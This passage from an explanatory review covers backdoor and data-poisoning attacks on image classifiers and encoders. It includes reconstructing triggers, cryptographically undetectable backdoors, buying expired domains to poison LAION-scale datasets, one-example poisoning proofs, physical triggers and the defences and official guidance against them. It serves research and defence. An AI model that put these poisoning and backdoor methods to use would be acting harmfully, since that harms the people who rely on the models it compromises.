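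Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning. As Wu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate, attack success after fine-tuning first increased and then fell sharply. They examined one clean-label attack to find out why. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning began, so it had little left to learn and its weights hardly changed. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more. An attacker who uses less poison may therefore plant a backdoor that better survives fine-tuning, provided the model learns it.

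Lowering the attack's success rate also doesn't guarantee that the model classifies triggered images correctly. A repaired model may stop labeling a horse image containing the trigger as a frog, but label it as a deer instead. Wu and colleagues found that repaired models gave triggered images the correct label less often on datasets with more classes.

Some methods were less sensitive to how much of the training data was poisoned. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons that change the output most when slightly disturbed, worked fairly well at all five poisoning rates, with a few exceptions. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, repairing the weights could also disable invisible triggers.

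Nearly 60% of the defences in the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues work on trained models. Across all types of defence, only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, and researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. If the training images are still available, filtering them and retraining may be safer, as 2026 results from Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest for backdoors with a single target class.

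### Triggers that the attacker never chose

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) show in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can often make their own if they have access to the model.

One method first adds noise and a denoiser to the model, as the later SmoothInv does, and computes large adversarial changes to images. In poisoned models, these changes often contain dense patches of colour. A person picks a suspicious patch, then crops it or copies its main colour to make a new trigger. This does not require the original trigger or the training data.

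For a five-class ImageNet model with a BadNets backdoor, the best new trigger succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger. New triggers also outperformed the originals in the other five ImageNet models in the main comparison. The same procedure, applied to clean models, produced patches that caused few errors.

The method doesn't require much expertise. Fifteen people with basic knowledge of machine learning, in three groups of five, judged which of 50 models were poisoned. The group using this method was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a group that saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for a group that saw maps of the pixels most important to the model.

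These findings are consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that other patterns failed to trigger their backdoor. An arbitrary pattern is unlikely to work, but a search guided by the model can find one that does. This makes a poisoned model more dangerous to its owner, because people other than the original attacker could exploit it, but the owner can also use the search to discover the backdoor. Sun and colleagues limit the claim to patches and say the method doesn't directly apply to watermarks, blended pictures or warps.

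### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who supplies the model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of certain kinds. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

One backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, then triggers the backdoor by making small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature. The model gives the answer the attacker wants on signed inputs and behaves like the original model on all others. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find any difference. Seeing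 one signed input doesn't help, because its signature is not valid for a different input. Only the key holder can therefore trigger this backdoor on new inputs, which is not true of the patches studied by Sun and colleagues.

Someone who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check. The paper gives another construction for that case, using a simpler type of model with random first-layer weights and a trained final layer. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from a distribution with a secret structure, then trains the final layer normally. Under the paper's assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to the weights and training data.

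Both proofs concern an attacker who builds the model or chooses its random numbers, and someone who only contributes poisoned images can do neither. In that case, the victim's network learns a statistical link between the trigger and a label, and no secret key protects that link. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think an ordinary watermark or single-pixel backdoor is undetectable, but it does rule out a universal test for backdoors in models from untrusted suppliers.

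*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend this kind of undetectability to modern networks. Its tests include Neural Cleanse, SmoothInv, pruning and five passes of fine-tuning. The paper notes that enough fine-tuning will remove any backdoor, because it amounts to retraining the model.

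## How practical are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Most backdoor experiments start with the poisoned images already in the training set. A real attacker has to get enough of them into that set and later give the trained model an image that contains the trigger.

### Getting images into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Anyone training on one of these datasets downloads the images from the original websites. Some of the domain names expire after the list is made, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and later users see different images.

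"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The shares and download counts are minimums.

| Dataset | Size | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | About 750,000 | 5 |
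| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | About 200,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | About 2,600 | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | About 4,400 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | About 610 | 7 |

To count dataset downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains that hosted images in each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

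The attacker can't edit the captions or labels, but can look for web addresses that already have the right one. For example, placing an image of a horse with the trigger at an address labelled "frog" creates an ordinary wrong-label poison. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to fool human reviewers. Making the trigger invisible therefore helps the attacker little during training on such a dataset. Invisibility matters more in smaller datasets that people check, and when the attacker later uses the backdoor on the trained model.

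After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so anyone downloading the dataset can reject images that differ from the ones the maintainers indexed. Carlini and colleagues also added this check as an option to the most popular download tool.

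Hashes help only if people check them. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. A strict check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes also cannot detect an image that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainer indexed it.

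### How many images does the attacker need?

Benchmark experiments commonly poison between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. Poisoning 1% of LAION-400M would take about 4 million images, a hundred times as many as $60 buys. But some attacks need a far smaller share. Chen and colleagues used 115 blended images, under 0.02% of their training set, and Yang, Huang and colleagues achieved a 74.4% success rate on CIFAR-10 with a single checkerboard image among 50,000.

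Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning a very small share of the training images for a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with class names. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, from web domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. In 60% of cases, the trained model assigned one chosen picture to the wrong class they had intended. The attack used no trigger and affected only that picture, so it was not a backdoor.

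Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total.

The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and adds one training example, $x_p = ru$, with the attacker's label. The attacker doesn't need to see any clean data, but must know four numbers:

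- $n$, the number of training examples
- $R$, the largest L2 size of a clean input
- $C$, the weight that training gives to errors
- $B$, a limit on the size of the model's output

The proof uses the fact that a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most other directions. Let $\tau$ be an upper limit on the cosine, positive or negative, between $u$ and every clean input. Suppose the trained weights $f$ gave the poisoned example a score below 1, which the loss function would still penalise. The weights would then have to satisfy

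$$f\cdot x_p \ge Cr^2 - Cn\tau Rr.$$

The first term is the poisoned example's pull on its own score, and the second is the most that all the clean examples together could pull the other way. If $r$ is large enough, the right side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The score must therefore be at least 1 whenever

$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac4C}\right).$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $Bx_p$ to an input, which raises the score by at least $B$. No clean input scores below $-B$, so the new score can't be negative, and the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

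The guarantee can require a poisoned example too large for any ordinary image file to hold. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. For a 95% chance that every cosine stays within the limit, $\tau$ must be about 0.09, so $r$ must be more than 4,000 times $R$.

The requirement is much lower if the attacker knows a direction that clean data never uses, such as a pixel that is always black. Clean examples then have no effect along that direction, and $r$ only has to exceed $1/\sqrt C$. The poisoned linear model also behaves exactly like the clean one on clean data. Gu and colleagues used a similar trigger, a bright corner pixel on handwritten digits, although their network was not linear.

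Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to neural networks with very wide, fully connected layers, no bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum), and weights that stay close to their random starting values during training. Without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the attacker can strengthen the backdoor's response by scaling up the trigger. The proof does not cover the convolutional networks and transformers in common use.

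In practice, much smaller poisoned examples worked. Peinemann and colleagues trained a fully connected network to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and one poisoned example made the network give the attacker's label to every triggered test image. That example was no larger than the largest clean image, but the trigger they added at test time was about four times as large. Triggered inputs were therefore at least three times the size of any clean image, so a simple range check would catch them. They say they did not study stealth, so the theorem doesn't show that one image can plant a faint watermark or single-pixel backdoor in a modern classifier.

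### Delivering the trigger

An attacker who can upload an image file controls every pixel in it, although JPEG compression or resizing may still damage the trigger. Attackers have much less control when the classifier gets its images from a camera.

Suppose a traffic sign is 60 centimetres wide and fills a 32-by-32-pixel image. One pixel then covers a square about 1.9 centimetres wide. A sticker of that size will rarely line up with the pixel grid. If it falls evenly across four pixels, each gets only a quarter of the change. As a car approaches, the sticker's position in the cropped image will also shift.

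A fine watermark is even more sensitive to alignment. Tilting the camera by 2 degrees moves the edges of a 224-by-224-pixel image by about 4 pixels. If the pattern has an independent random sign at each pixel, a shift of one pixel destroys the match. Poor light also weakens a printed pattern by reducing its contrast.

These are estimates, but the available measurements are consistent with them. Ning and colleagues' noise rarely worked after they photographed it on a screen. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on an attack against traffic-sign recognition, notes that digital triggers are hard to use in the physical world and highly vulnerable to environmental factors.

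Physical objects make more reliable triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports tests of seven objects on face-recognition models, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Common objects could work well without digital editing, but earrings failed. The defences tested consistently failed to stop the attacks.

Such objects are visible, so their stealth depends on looking ordinary. But anyone who happens to wear the same sunglasses may set off the backdoor and reveal it. A sticker on a sign has a similar drawback, because it affects every vehicle that passes. Researchers have tried to give attackers more control by using triggers such as laser points or, in *FIGhost*, fluorescent ink, which can be hard to see in normal light and glow under an ultraviolet lamp.

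Finding a physical trigger in a finished model is also difficult. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for identifying likely triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The real trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Backdoors in image encoders

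Many current image systems build on an encoder, a network that converts a picture into a list of features. In self-supervised learning, developers train the encoder without labels. They alter each photograph in two ways, such as by cropping it or removing its colour, and train the encoder to give both versions similar features. Other people can then download the encoder and train a small classifier on top of it, so one backdoored encoder can affect many classifiers.

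Invisible triggers designed for ordinary classifiers work poorly on self-supervised encoders. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested WaNet's warp on six pairs of datasets, using one dataset in each pair to train the encoder and the other to train the classifier. The average success rate was only 10.9%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the way the encoder learns. If an encoder $F$ is perfectly trained to ignore a set of alterations, and the trigger $T$ is one of them, then

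$$F(T(x)) = F(A(x))$$

for every image $x$ and every other alteration $A$ in the set. A classifier that receives only these features cannot tell a triggered image from a harmlessly altered one. Real encoders are not perfect and a warp is not one of the usual alterations, but Zhang and colleagues found that the features of warped and altered images overlapped heavily.

Their own attack trains a generator to produce a different trigger for each image. The loss rewards colours that differ from those produced by the usual alterations, features that resemble those of the target class, and an image close to the original. The attacker alternates between training the generator and training the encoder.

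| Encoder | Success (chosen class) | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, average of six dataset pairs | 99.09% | 73.10% | 72.96% |
| ImageNet, average of three classification tasks | 98.66% | 83.91% | 83.59% |
| CLIP | 99.95% | 68.98% | 70.6% |

On the ImageNet encoder, the hidden-message trigger of Li, Li and colleagues succeeded only 11% of the time. In the CLIP test, the new trigger had a PSNR of 30.1, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels. Several of the watermarks used against ordinary classifiers were fainter.

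The new trigger also evaded the Beatrix detector. On a CIFAR-10 encoder, Beatrix flagged 499 of 500 images with a visible patch but none of 500 images with the new trigger.

To achieve these results, an attacker must retrain a clean encoder and persuade others to use the altered copy. An earlier invisible attack called CTRL needs only poisoned data, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 61.9% to 85.3% depending on the training method. Zhang and colleagues say that such data-only attacks also need the classifier's images to resemble those used to train the encoder.

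The two CLIP experiments each tested a different part of a realistic attack. Zhang and colleagues planted an invisible trigger, but they controlled the training. Carlini and colleagues changed only web images and did not use a trigger. Neither experiment shows that an attacker could plant an invisible backdoor in a CLIP-style model through web images alone.

### Known cases

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper. They looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

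In their LAION-400M search, Carlini and colleagues could examine only a sample of the affected domains because about 180 million of the dataset's images had changed in some way. They counted an image as changed only if its CLIP features were noticeably different, so the search might have missed a faint trigger on an otherwise identical picture.

People have poisoned deployed systems, but no known case involves a watermark or single-pixel backdoor in an image classifier. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who manipulated Google's image search by submitting pictures with a false, antisemitic label. Neither attack used a hidden trigger. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no deployed classifier has such a backdoor, because a working backdoor stays inactive in ordinary tests.

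### Official advice

NIST describes its 2025 taxonomy as voluntary guidance for identifying, addressing and managing attacks on machine learning. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, it is meant mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find and remove backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that organisations can reduce the threat but can't be certain of removing it. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect a backdoor, especially as models grew larger. Statistical checks of the weights were faster but became much less effective on large, complex models. Even after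 a repair, some of the backdoor may remain.

The programme concentrated on finished models, so its results say little about how well filters can find poisoned images in a dataset.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering of incoming data, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Cinà and colleagues add that only trusted people should be able to change training data, and that organisations should record who changed what. Such records can help trace an attack even when nobody can see the trigger.
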